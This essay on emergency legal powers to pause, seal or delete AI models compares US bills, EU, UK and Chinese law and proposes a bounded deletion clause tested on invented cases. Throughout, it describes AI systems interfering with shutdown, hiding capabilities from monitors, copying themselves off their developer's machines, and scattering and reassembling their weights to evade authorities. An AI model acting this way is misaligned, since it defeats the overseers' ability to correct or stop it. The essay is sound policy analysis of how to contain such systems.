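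Such a sample would probably catch honest errors better than pretexts, since a dishonest official will write down a respectable reason. To look for pretexts, researchers could check whether officials treat similar cases alike, or whether they give more orders against people who have recently been in dispute with the government. To look for widening, they could compare the first uses of a power with those ten years later and ask whether the original legislators would have recognised the later ones.

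Independent testers could settle the dispute over Fable more directly by trying the reported jailbreak on the version Anthropic withdrew on 12 June, then giving the same task to GPT-5.5 and other models that were public at the time. If Fable revealed much more than the others, the government had a good reason to act quickly. If it revealed no more, the testers would still need to learn what officials knew that day to tell a mistake from a pretext.

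## What AI laws and bills now let officials order quickly

The objection to the reversible-only limit assumes a law that lets officials stop a model at once but forbids them to destroy it. Congress has not passed such a law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI safety, but these mainly make developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and none lets an official order a model offline within hours.

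For now, the dilemma exists mostly in bills, and the AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to the rule its critics have in mind.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January.

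The Secretary of Homeland Security holds the emergency power but must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Once the Homeland Security Secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred", he or she may order the developer to take "proportionate" action. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives gives four examples: stopping the model from running, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts, and shutting the system down. The developer must then preserve the weights and the telemetry (automatic records of how the system ran), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied.

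All four examples are reversible, but the bill never says that an order must be. An order "may include" the listed actions, which leaves room to argue for others. Only the duty to preserve the weights clearly rules out deleting a model altogether. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says that records are preserved to learn from failures, so this limit may be a by-product of keeping evidence. A developer could still obey an order to wipe a spare copy from a compromised machine if it kept another copy. The duty wouldn't block an order to destroy chips, because that wouldn't affect the weights. A court would probably reject such an order, though, because judges tend to interpret an open-ended list by its examples, and every example here is a way of switching something off.

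A developer that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington at any time in the first 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no expiry date for an order, so a pause could last indefinitely.

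### A late trigger and a short reach

The trigger causes more delay than the list of orders does, because a covered incident must have happened before the emergency power applies. The bill has the department consider graduated measures for cases with "evidence of a credible risk", but that passage concerns the equipment that developers must maintain, and the emergency power has no equivalent wording.

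Some of the listed incidents can occur well before any harm, such as an AI system interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The list also includes an AI system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, so the Secretary could act early in an autonomous spread. It does not include theft of the weights by a person, which is the most familiar way to lose a model.

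A developer has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so an official who has an hour to act, as in the rented server example, may also hear of it too late.

Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count either. Broadband Breakfast notes that Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents left that environment when they got onto another company's network. The developer's lawyer would point to "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and the dispute could easily outlast the emergency.

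Even a valid order may go to the wrong company. The bill covers a business if it offers an AI system to others, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. A hosting company that rents out a server would not normally qualify, nor would a thief or a laboratory with no revenue. The department can update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, so it could perhaps bring in some hosting companies. It has no similar power to add theft to the list of incidents.

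If Congress added "delete the model" to the permitted orders and changed nothing else, the bill would still fail in the cases where a permanent step seems most likely to help. The official in the rented-server example would still lack a covered incident, and could give an order only to the developer, whose own copy is not the problem. If an AI system had copied itself onto a few outside machines, the trigger would be met, but the developer could neither delete those copies nor switch them off.

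The same definitions could also lead officials to overreact. Loss of control includes an AI system behaving "contrary to the instruction" of its operator in a high-stakes context while pursuing an unintended goal. On a broad reading, a routine error by a hospital's scheduling assistant might qualify. The word "proportionate" would then be the main safeguard against a needless shutdown.

### The FRONTIER Act's stricter limit

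The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives the same day, would let the Secretary of Commerce act on an "imminent catastrophic risk" before harm occurs. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without human oversight, or a model that evades control.

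The Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, its release, or its use inside the company. These orders apply to internal use and regardless of the developer's revenue, so they would have covered OpenAI's hacking test. It is less clear that the test met the trigger for an order. The damage at Hugging Face was probably far below $1 billion, so the government would have had to base its case on what the models might do next.

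A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it when they are met. Stating the conditions addresses much of the Center for Data Innovation's complaint about the unpublished conditions in Anthropic's settlement.

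In exchange, the developer loses early access to a judge. It has 10 days to request a hearing at the Commerce Department, which then has 30 days to decide. The government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Courts can hear constitutional claims right away, but they can't review the provisional order on other grounds until a final one replaces it, so a mistaken pause could last about six weeks before that review. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, allows an immediate court challenge but lets an order last indefinitely.

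The bill's provisional and final orders cover only "suspending or restricting", which does not include deletion. The bill is therefore a clearer example of the reversible-only limit than the AI Kill Switch Act. It is also stricter than the limit's defenders describe, because they would postpone a permanent act until a court or panel had heard both sides, while the bill lets nobody order one later. When the 90 days run out, the Secretary can only renew the suspension.

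The bill treats theft more seriously than the AI Kill Switch Act does, but this makes little difference in practice. Copying weights without permission is a "critical safety incident" that developers must report, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An emergency order, however, requires a separate finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and it binds only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. An order therefore wouldn't bind a thief, or a hosting company that has never heard of the developer.

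The definition of catastrophic risk mentions a developer's "storage" of a model, and an order can depend on whether specified security measures are in place. Commerce could probably suspend use of a model until its developer secured the weights, but the suspension would come too late to help if the weights had already been stolen.

The speed of these orders would also depend on a small new office. The Secretary must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security, who cannot veto an order. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's other duties, including licensing outside evaluators, reviewing incident reports and collecting fees. An office with that workload would need night staff to help with a theft that takes half an hour.

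*Congress moves at tech pace* praised how quickly the bill appeared, seven weeks after a longer discussion draft. Progress has since slowed. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place, but Broadband Breakfast found that no bill text had followed by the end of the month. The emergency provisions described here come from the July text and may change.

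### Licences, judges and polite requests

Two newer proposals would have the government exercise more of its control before an emergency. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that its sponsors outlined on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

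*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that MONITOR and the SAFE AI draft share a basic structure with the revised FRONTIER Act. Under all three, a regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

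A licensing requirement keeps a dangerous model off the market until someone has examined it. That step is reversible, and there is plenty of time to take it. But it does little if someone steals the unreleased model during the examination. Evaluators inside the company could help more, because the problem at OpenAI in June and July was a lack of knowledge about what its own staff had already seen.

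Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Anthropic's proposal would give officials the least power. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the trigger as a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who find such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing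 their assessment.

Commerce would then have to persuade a judge. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, considers a court-enforceable test an improvement on voluntary principles, but warns that much will depend on how the bill defines "imminent" and who bears the burden of proof. American judges can issue temporary orders within a day, sometimes without hearing the other side, so the court need not be slow. Still, this draft would require slow authority even for a pause, so the charge of under-reaction is much stronger against it than against either House bill.

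Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the draft would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

Today the government can ask a company to restrict a model's release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, which cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had since approved a broad launch. A request needs no trigger, finding or deadline, and no court reviews it. It is reversible, and a company is free to refuse, though one that depends on the government's goodwill may feel unable to. An official who wants a release delayed by tomorrow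 could probably get that faster by asking than by using anything in the bills.

Only one well-known American proposal may have gone further, a model bill that the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published in April 2024. It would have created an agency to license advanced AI and given its head emergency powers. Critics at the time read those powers as allowing officials to seize and destroy hardware and software. No member of Congress introduced the bill. Later bills did not provide for quick destruction, perhaps because their sponsors saw little support for it or never considered it.

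### Europe, Britain and China

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It may request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Act does not require it to act within hours. A recall takes a model out of use but does not require anyone to delete it.

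A less noticed provision of the AI Act applies the EU's general product-safety enforcement rules to AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. Those 2019 rules let national authorities order a business to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous product, and the possible orders include "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable". The business normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an order is made, but in an urgent case the authority can act first and hear from the business afterwards. Lawmakers wrote the list of orders with toys and electrical goods in mind, and it is unclear how an authority would "destroy" software that runs in another country.

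A proposed British amendment described by Computer Weekly concerns data centres, so unlike the American bills, it could cover a copy of an AI model outside its developer's control.

China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI among the risks that authorities should prepare for. The country's Cybersecurity Law lets them temporarily restrict communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, the central government's cabinet. Under rules from 2023, regulators can also order a company to suspend a generative AI service. These orders are reversible and wide-reaching, and the provisions don't mention deleting a model. A Chinese official might face less of the problem, since the state can usually keep control of a machine after finding it.

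### Older powers that allow destruction

Some general emergency laws let officials order the destruction of property, a power the AI bills leave out. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that provide for such destruction, with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate, and existing law must be inadequate. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. A British minister who was sure that wiping a server would prevent a catastrophe might therefore be able to order it lawfully without an AI statute.

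American law has no close equivalent for ordinary emergencies at home. Its main economic emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Blocking is reversible, but the statute also lets the president "direct and compel" certain uses of such property. A lawyer might argue that this includes ordering the owner to delete a file, but that would be a stretch, because Congress allowed outright confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the country. Officials used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic in June.

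The military has broader powers. In 2016, US Cyber Command broke into servers that Islamic State used for propaganda, deleted files and locked the group's administrators out. Some of the material later reappeared on other servers, as a stolen model might. A 2018 statute confirmed that the military may conduct cyber operations to defend the country, including secret ones, when properly authorised. The Defense Department must tell Congress about sensitive operations within 48 hours, but that notice can come after the files have been deleted. If a foreign army held stolen model weights, American officials would not need a new AI law to try to delete them.

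In wartime, the government may also destroy property. In December 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' depots in Manila before Japanese troops could capture them, and in 1952 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the companies nothing. American law also still recognises an old defence for pulling down a house to stop a fire, although it is unclear how a judge would apply it to a rented server.

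Officials can also order deletion under slower legal powers. In 2021, a Federal Trade Commission settlement required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. The Commission was enforcing consumer law, and the process took far longer than a night.

The table compares the powers for which both a trigger and a form of outside review are reasonably clear.

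| Law or bill | Status | Trigger | Strongest order | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | A covered incident has occurred | Shutdown, with weights preserved | Court challenge within 60 days |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Introduced, revision expected | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension | Court, but only after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Imminent risk above a set size | Block on release or use | Judge decides first |
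| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | Necessary and appropriate to act | Withdrawal or recall | EU courts, afterwards |
| Civil Contingencies Act | In force | Serious emergency, other law inadequate | Destruction of property | Parliament, within seven days |
| US military cyber operations | In force | Defence of the country, with authorisation | Deletion of files, mainly abroad | Notice to Congress, often afterwards |

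The newest AI-specific laws and bills permit the mildest orders. That supports an argument for writing a narrow exception into an AI statute, because otherwise a government that feels it must destroy something will look for a general power with vaguer conditions. But the argument is much stronger for a stolen copy abroad than for one at home. Inside the United States, investigators who want to wipe a private server in peacetime would mostly need a warrant or an uncertain legal defence, so without an exception, most officials there would have no quick, lawful way to take a permanent step.

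An exception would not close off the broader powers by itself, either. The FRONTIER Act includes a clause meant to do this, which makes the Act the only means any federal official, "including the President", can use to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could ask a court to block any order that bypassed the Act. However, the clause protects only frontier developers, and only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. Officials could give a different reason, such as espionage or trade. The clause would also leave the military free to delete a stolen copy from a foreign server, since the thief is not the developer the clause protects.

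## How an exception could be bounded

A legislature that wants to let officials take a permanent step quickly could borrow from two existing laws. Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* lets the government delete data on a company's computers during a serious cyberattack. An American trade secrets law, printed in GovInfo's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*, lets a judge order the seizure of stolen files before the person holding them knows about the case.

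Neither is a complete model. Australian ministers can authorise a deletion, but nobody outside the government has to agree. In the American law a judge has to agree, but can order only a seizure, which a later hearing can reverse. An exception for AI would need to combine the Australian act with the American approval. (The Australian provisions described here date from October 2023. The *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024) later extended the Act to storage systems that hold business-critical data.)

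### A short list and a written finding

A closed list names the permanent acts that officials may order and forbids all others. This helps prevent a power to delete stolen weights from expanding to cover anything the government finds threatening. The list for AI could be short, because permanent acts seem likely to help only when a file or system has escaped to a few known places. It could let officials delete stolen weights or a self-spreading AI program, but not destroy chips or do anything likely to injure people.

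A closed list can still be too broad. The Australian list has ten entries, but one lets the agency "access, add, restore, copy, alter or delete data" on an affected computer, which is nearly everything an intruder could do. A list can also be too narrow, if thieves store weights in a way the drafters did not anticipate. Only the legislature should be able to add entries, and it will sometimes act too slowly.

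Officials should also have to write down which reversible steps they considered and why each would fail. This guards against comparing a permanent step only with doing nothing. American judges must make a similar finding before they order a seizure. Specific facts must clearly show that an ordinary court order would be inadequate because the person would evade or ignore it.

Officials could paste the same paragraph into every application, but a checklist would make that harder. They would record whether the hosting company has answered the phone, whether its internet providers have blocked the server's traffic, whether investigators can encrypt the disks, and when police can reach the building. If each answer has a name and a time beside it, an official would have to lie about something other people can check in order to skip a step.

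### Reversible steps first, and how sure to be

Considering a reversible step is different from trying it. In Australia, the minister can send in a government agency only if directing the company to act would not be practical and effective, and the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. The minister must also show the company a draft and give it 24 hours to comment, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. A rule like this catches cases where a reversible step works even though everyone expected it to fail.

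But an attempt can warn the thief, who may then send the files early. For this reason, American judges can keep a seizure secret if the person would otherwise hide or destroy the material. Attempts also take time. Three 15-minute attempts in a row would use 45 of the 60 minutes available to the official with the rented server. Investigators should therefore make them at the same time, while somebody else prepares the wipe but does not start it.

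The evidence threshold is harder to set. Under the earlier decision rule and its illustrative numbers, wiping the rented server is worthwhile if the chance of a real theft is above about 5%, assuming no reversible step works. A legislature could write that figure into the statute, but the threshold under the rule falls by roughly half if the official claims to be preventing twice the loss.

"More likely than not" is a blunter test, which stays the same however large the claimed harm is. If the chance of a real theft is 20%, the official must wait, even though on the same numbers acting at once would save about 147 units on balance. A lower fixed standard, such as "reasonable grounds to suspect", would avoid some of that loss but allow more false alarms.

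Better evidence would help more than better wording. Developers could compute hashes of thousands of fragments of each model's weights and deposit them with a court in advance. Investigators who suspected that a server held a copy of the model could then look for matching fragments and, if they found them, be nearly certain within minutes. A careful thief could defeat this check by encrypting the weights before they reached the server, or by rounding them, which would change every hash.

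### A judge on call

Requiring approval from someone outside the executive is the main protection against the exception being used as a pretext. The Australian minister needs the agreement of the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister, each of whom can give it by telephone and write it down within 48 hours. That would stop a reckless official but do much less to stop a government with a grudge against a company, because all three ministers belong to that government.

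Britain has a similar power, "equipment interference", which means hacking into phones and computers. A minister or police chief issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, has to approve it. According to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024*, from the office that oversees these powers, commissioners considered 3,036 targeted hacking warrants in 2024 and refused eight.

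A refusal rate of 0.3% could mean that commissioners approve applications without proper scrutiny, or that officials don't send weak ones because they know a judge will read them. Across all the powers IPCO oversees, commissioners asked applicants for more information in 93 cases, and approved most of those applications only after an explanation or a revision. We can't tell from these figures which reading is right. A government could find out by mixing invented weak applications in with the real ones and counting how many were approved.

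Having a judge ready to decide quickly at any hour is expensive. Britain's 13 commissioners each work 80 days a year, or 1,040 days in total. Keeping one judge awake around the clock takes 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year, slightly more than all 13 provide. A rota for AI emergencies would probably have to rely on judges who agree to be woken at home, and their judgment may be worse in the middle of the night.

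The statute also needs a rule for when no judge responds. For urgent hacking, *Part 5 Equipment interference* of the British statute lets officials issue a warrant before a commissioner approves it. The commissioner has until the end of the third working day to do so. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the government temporarily extended that deadline to the ninth working day. There were 565 urgent hacking warrants in 2024, almost a fifth of the total.

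Approval afterwards makes sense for surveillance, because officers can stop listening if a judge objects. Under the interception rules in the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a refusal does not make what they have already done unlawful. But if officials delete a file, a judge who refuses approval the next day is too late to prevent the deletion.

A permanent step therefore needs a stricter fallback. If three judges are on call and each answers nine calls in ten, the chance that none answers is one in a thousand, provided their failures are unrelated. An attack on the telephone network would stop calls from reaching all three. Gruetzemacher suggests that in the worst loss-of-control emergencies, drastic shutdowns might have to go ahead by default if nobody can reach the people in charge. When no judge can be reached, the power to delete should be narrower than normal, for example limited to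 a single machine and subject to a second agency's agreement.

An official who preferred the fallback might not try hard to reach a judge, so all calls should go through a system that records them. Officials also need to practise the night procedures. IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers* mentions an error, since corrected, that the Home Office made in 2021 over the signing of out-of-hours warrants.

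### One operation, and no prize for the agency

An order that covers one operation and then lapses prevents officials from turning an emergency into a routine, as American presidents did with export controls. Australian authorisations last at most 20 days, and the minister must revoke one that is no longer necessary. But the minister can issue a new one in the same terms as soon as the old one ends, after considering how many there have been. An order lasting 48 hours should be enough for a deletion that takes minutes.

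Expiry works better for a stolen file than for a spreading system, which may have moved to new machines by the time a judge approves a list of the old ones. Australian authorisations must specify a particular company and system and can't cover a whole class. An order against a spreading system would instead have to describe the program and cover any machine that carries it.

Officials might also invoke the power because they want the model for themselves. An agency that recovers stolen weights from a server could easily keep a copy. The American seizure law has a good safeguard against this. The company that requests a seizure may not take part in it or look at what the officers take. The court holds the material offline, and any technical expert who helps must have no connection to the company.

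The same rule for AI would bar the agency that asks for an order from keeping, running or studying the model. The rule would be hard to enforce against an intelligence service, which could get a copy through a contractor or another agency. It could also exclude the government's best engineers from the operation if they work for the agency that raised the alarm. A legislature could avoid this by giving the court its own small technical team.

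Wiping a server can destroy the evidence that the wipe was a mistake, so officials should have to copy the logs elsewhere first. Logs are small, and copying a gigabyte takes about eight seconds at one gigabit per second. They may show who rented the machine and whether someone had already copied the weights elsewhere, which would make the wipe useless. But a thief who controls the server can edit its logs, so investigators should also get the internet provider's records, which the thief probably can't reach.

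### Answering for the order afterwards

An order and the reasons for it should become public within days, so that voters, rivals and the company's customers can judge it. The version of the AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. House of Representatives is weaker. It requires a report to Congress after each order but sets no deadline, and it exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws. Some details have to stay secret, such as a flaw in software that millions of people still use. Officials could use that as an excuse to withhold more than they need to, so the judge who approved the order should decide what to withhold.

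In an American seizure case, the court must hold a hearing within seven days unless those affected agree to another date, and whoever asked for the seizure must prove the facts again with the other side present. Five Minute Law's *Ex Parte Seizure Orders Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) describes a judge who made an order over a man's laptop without hearing from him, then brought both sides to court only two days later. The judge thought the man would suffer no damage even if the order was wrong, because he would get the laptop back once an expert had copied it. A hearing could not restore a wiped disk, so its owner could get only money.

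Compensation still matters. A company that asks for a seizure has to deposit security with the court beforehand, and anyone harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue the company. A government can pay without a deposit, and it should compensate bystanders whether or not the order was justified, because they lost their files for everyone else's benefit.

Companies that obey also need protection. Under a related power in the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, a company that follows a minister's direction in good faith is not liable for damages. Officials should be personally liable only for misleading the judge, since liability for honest mistakes would make many of them hesitate.

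### Sealed copies and split keys

Some deletions become reversible if officials first make a sealed copy, which no single person can open. They encrypt the file with a random key, split the key among several holders and delete every other copy. If a court later decides that the deletion was a mistake, enough of the holders combine their parts of the key to restore the file.

Splitting a key works like drawing a line on graph paper. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the key, but a single point doesn't help, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. If three holders must agree, the line becomes a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) describe a related method, threshold encryption, in which enough holders can decrypt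 a message together, but a group one person short learns nothing.

A sealed copy is effectively deleted if its key is lost. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three to open the result. Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee lost his part, so nobody could ever read the votes and the association had to start again. Heise's *WTF* reports that any two of the three parts will be enough in future.

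If fewer holders are needed to use the key, it is less likely to be lost but easier to steal. Suppose that in a given year each holder has a 5% chance of losing their part of the key and a 5% chance that a thief copies it, and that these events are independent.

| Holders needed to open the copy | Chance nobody can open it after a year | Chance thieves have enough parts to open it |
|---|---|---|
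| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |

For AI weights, requiring four of seven holders to open the copy is a reasonable choice. IANA, which manages the internet's address system, has a similar arrangement for the device that holds the system's master key. Its *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven officers to activate the device, and they must come from separate organisations with no ties to the companies that run the system. This independence matters more than the exact numbers. If all seven holders worked for one government, one minister could order them to open the copy, so some should live abroad.

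A sealed copy still leaves a risk of theft. A thief who copies the encrypted file can wait years for a chance to get the key. The whole key must also exist briefly on the machine that does the encrypting, and if that server has been hijacked, the thief may be watching. If a leak of the model would be catastrophic enough, even a tiny chance of one can outweigh the loss from deletion. For a loss of 1,000,000 units, as in the earlier example, a 0.02% chance per year gives an expected loss of 200 units a year, more than the 60 units lost by deletion.

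That could eventually justify a court in ordering deletion, but it is a poor reason for an official to delete tonight, because the same risk over the two weeks the court takes to decide comes to only about 8 units. Whenever officials have time to make a sealed copy and a safe place to keep it, they can delete the rest under the ordinary reversible-only limit, without an exception.

### A model clause

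The clause below states these bounds in about 150 words. A "duty judge" is a judge on a 24-hour on-call rota.

A bounded exception could let an official order the deletion of stolen model weights, or of a self-spreading AI program, from domestic machines described in the order, along with any files that investigators cannot separate in time. A duty judge would first have to find in writing that specific facts make it more likely than not that grave, permanent harm will come before a full hearing, that no reversible step (including sealed storage) would prevent it, and that deletion would prevent much of it. Officials would have to try reversible steps first, unless trying would defeat the order's purpose. If no duty judge answered within 15 minutes, a second agency could approve deletion from one machine. Each order would permit one operation and lapse after 48 hours. No agency could keep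 or use the model. Officials would have to preserve the logs and, within seven days, publish the order and justify it in court. The state would compensate bystanders. Obeying an order in good faith would create no liability, but knowingly misleading the judge would.

### Three invented cases

| Case | Finding | Approver | Time to a decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights on a rented domestic server | Reversible steps tried, none will work within the hour | Duty judge | 0.7 hours | Approved, disks wiped |
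| Self-spreading system on 4,000 private computers | Blocking its traffic slows it but does not stop it | Duty judge | 9 hours | Approved, if other countries act too |
| Developer's only copy of a paused model | Sealed storage would be enough | Duty judge | 3 hours | Refused, copy sealed |

In the case of the rented server, the official now has better evidence. Fragments in the server's memory match hashes that the developer deposited with the court, and the developer's duty engineer says nobody approved a transfer to that address. The disks hold 20 terabytes, two of which are the stolen weights. The renter's software has encrypted the weights and scattered them among other customers' files.

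In the first 25 minutes, the hosting company does not answer. One of its two internet providers blocks the server's traffic, but nobody on duty at the other is allowed to do so. The police are 90 minutes away. Copying the disks would take more than four hours at ten gigabits per second, and encrypting them would take about ten hours.

The judge answers at minute 30 and asks whether investigators could erase only the weights. They can't find all the pieces in time. She approves the wipe at minute 42, and the drives' built-in erase command finishes a few minutes later. By then, a second team has saved the logs and copied about 1.5 terabytes of customers' files to the court's storage. The wipe destroys the remaining files, and the state has to pay for them. If nobody had found the matching fragments and the chance of a theft had stayed at one in five, the judge would have had to refuse, and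 the weights would have gone abroad at midnight.

**The 4,000 computers.** A small AI system is spreading between home computers through a flaw in a popular program and has begun breaking into hospital networks. Internet providers have slowed it by blocking the addresses it uses, but the number of infected machines still doubles every day. Investigators can now send it a command to delete itself, much as the FBI did with malware. But the system attaches itself to its victims' documents, and in three of 300 tests the command destroyed some of those documents.

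Testing takes most of the nine hours, and by then there are about 5,200 infected machines, a fifth of them abroad. The flawed program's maker needs three days to distribute a fix. If officials clean only the machines at home, the copies abroad will grow back to 5,200 in about 2.3 days, before the fix arrives. If other governments send the command at the same time and 2% of all copies survive, they will take 5.6 days to grow back, and the fix will arrive first.

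The judge therefore approves the order on condition that the other governments take part. About 40 people in this country will probably lose documents for good. Even then, the system may survive. Gruetzemacher warns that a capable system could split up its weights, hide the pieces on consumers' devices and reassemble itself once the authorities seemed from the news to be relaxing. The order lapses after 48 hours, so officials will need a new finding if the system reassembles itself after that.

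A developer paused a model after it copied itself onto two outside machines, which engineers have since cleaned. The only remaining copy is in the developer's data centre. An official wants to delete it tonight because a spy on the staff might steal it or a new chief executive might switch it back on. The model counts as a self-spreading AI program, so the request falls within paragraph 1.

The deletion request fails under paragraph 2 because nothing is about to happen within hours, so the judge has time to hear the developer as well. The developer's engineers can disconnect the machines at once, encrypt two terabytes in about an hour and divide the key among seven holders. No spy or chief executive could then use the model without four of the key holders. The official also asks that the agency keep a copy for research, but paragraph 6 forbids this. The judge orders sealed storage, and a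 court can still order the deletion next month after a full hearing.

### Machines abroad and other acts that resist bounding

The case of the 4,000 computers depended on other governments agreeing. Without that agreement, an official who wanted to clean the foreign machines would have to break into them, and hardly any of the bounds would hold. A domestic judge has no authority abroad. The owners couldn't realistically attend a hearing, and their government might treat the deletion as an attack and retaliate, a harm that no checklist covers. The official's own government would be tempted to keep the operation secret, which would prevent publication and therefore most of the review.

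The clause borrows its limits from laws that also mostly stop at the border. Australian ministers may not authorise "offensive cyber action" against whoever is responsible for an incident. The American trade-secret law applies to theft abroad if the thief is American or committed part of the theft in the United States, but it doesn't allow American officers to collect a server from another country.

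Friendly governments could solve much of this in advance by agreeing that each will submit the others' deletion orders to its own duty judge. Chatham House recommends drafting such agreements before a crisis, citing an American proposal to phase down a group of greenhouse gases that was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016. It also suggests rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries and crisis back-channels between decision-makers. The back-channels might help even with a hostile government, which has its own reasons to fear a spreading AI system, but not if that government was the thief. Attacking its machines would be a military decision, and a clause about emergency deletions should not cover it.

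Some acts are hard to limit even within a country's own borders. Releasing an AI system to hunt another one can't be restricted to a single operation that lapses after 48 hours, because the system might keep running after the order expires. Shutting down a region's electricity is reversible in theory, but no judge can limit the shutdown to the machines causing the emergency or compensate the people it kills. Gruetzemacher would allow a widespread shutdown of power and production only with extremely high confidence in the threat and approval at the highest political level, and he admits that such confidence may not come quickly. Approval by one judge on a "more likely than not" standard would be far too weak a safeguard for that decision.

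### Too loose, or too tight

Defenders of the strict limit would say that the rented server case shows a failure of preparation. The official had to destroy strangers' files because nobody at the hosting company or the internet provider was there to answer the phone. If the law had required both to staff a night line, the transfer could have been stopped reversibly. They would add that as sealed copies and fast encryption improve, the clause will have almost no honest uses left but will still be open to abuse. This is a strong argument for requiring night lines first, but a weaker one for relying on them alone, since a thief can look for the one hosting company that ignores the requirement.

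They would also distrust the judge, who hears only one side, at midnight, and has about ten minutes to find a flaw in it. And they would expect the list in paragraph 1 to grow, because a legislature frightened by the next scandal could add "models with inadequate safeguards" in an afternoon.

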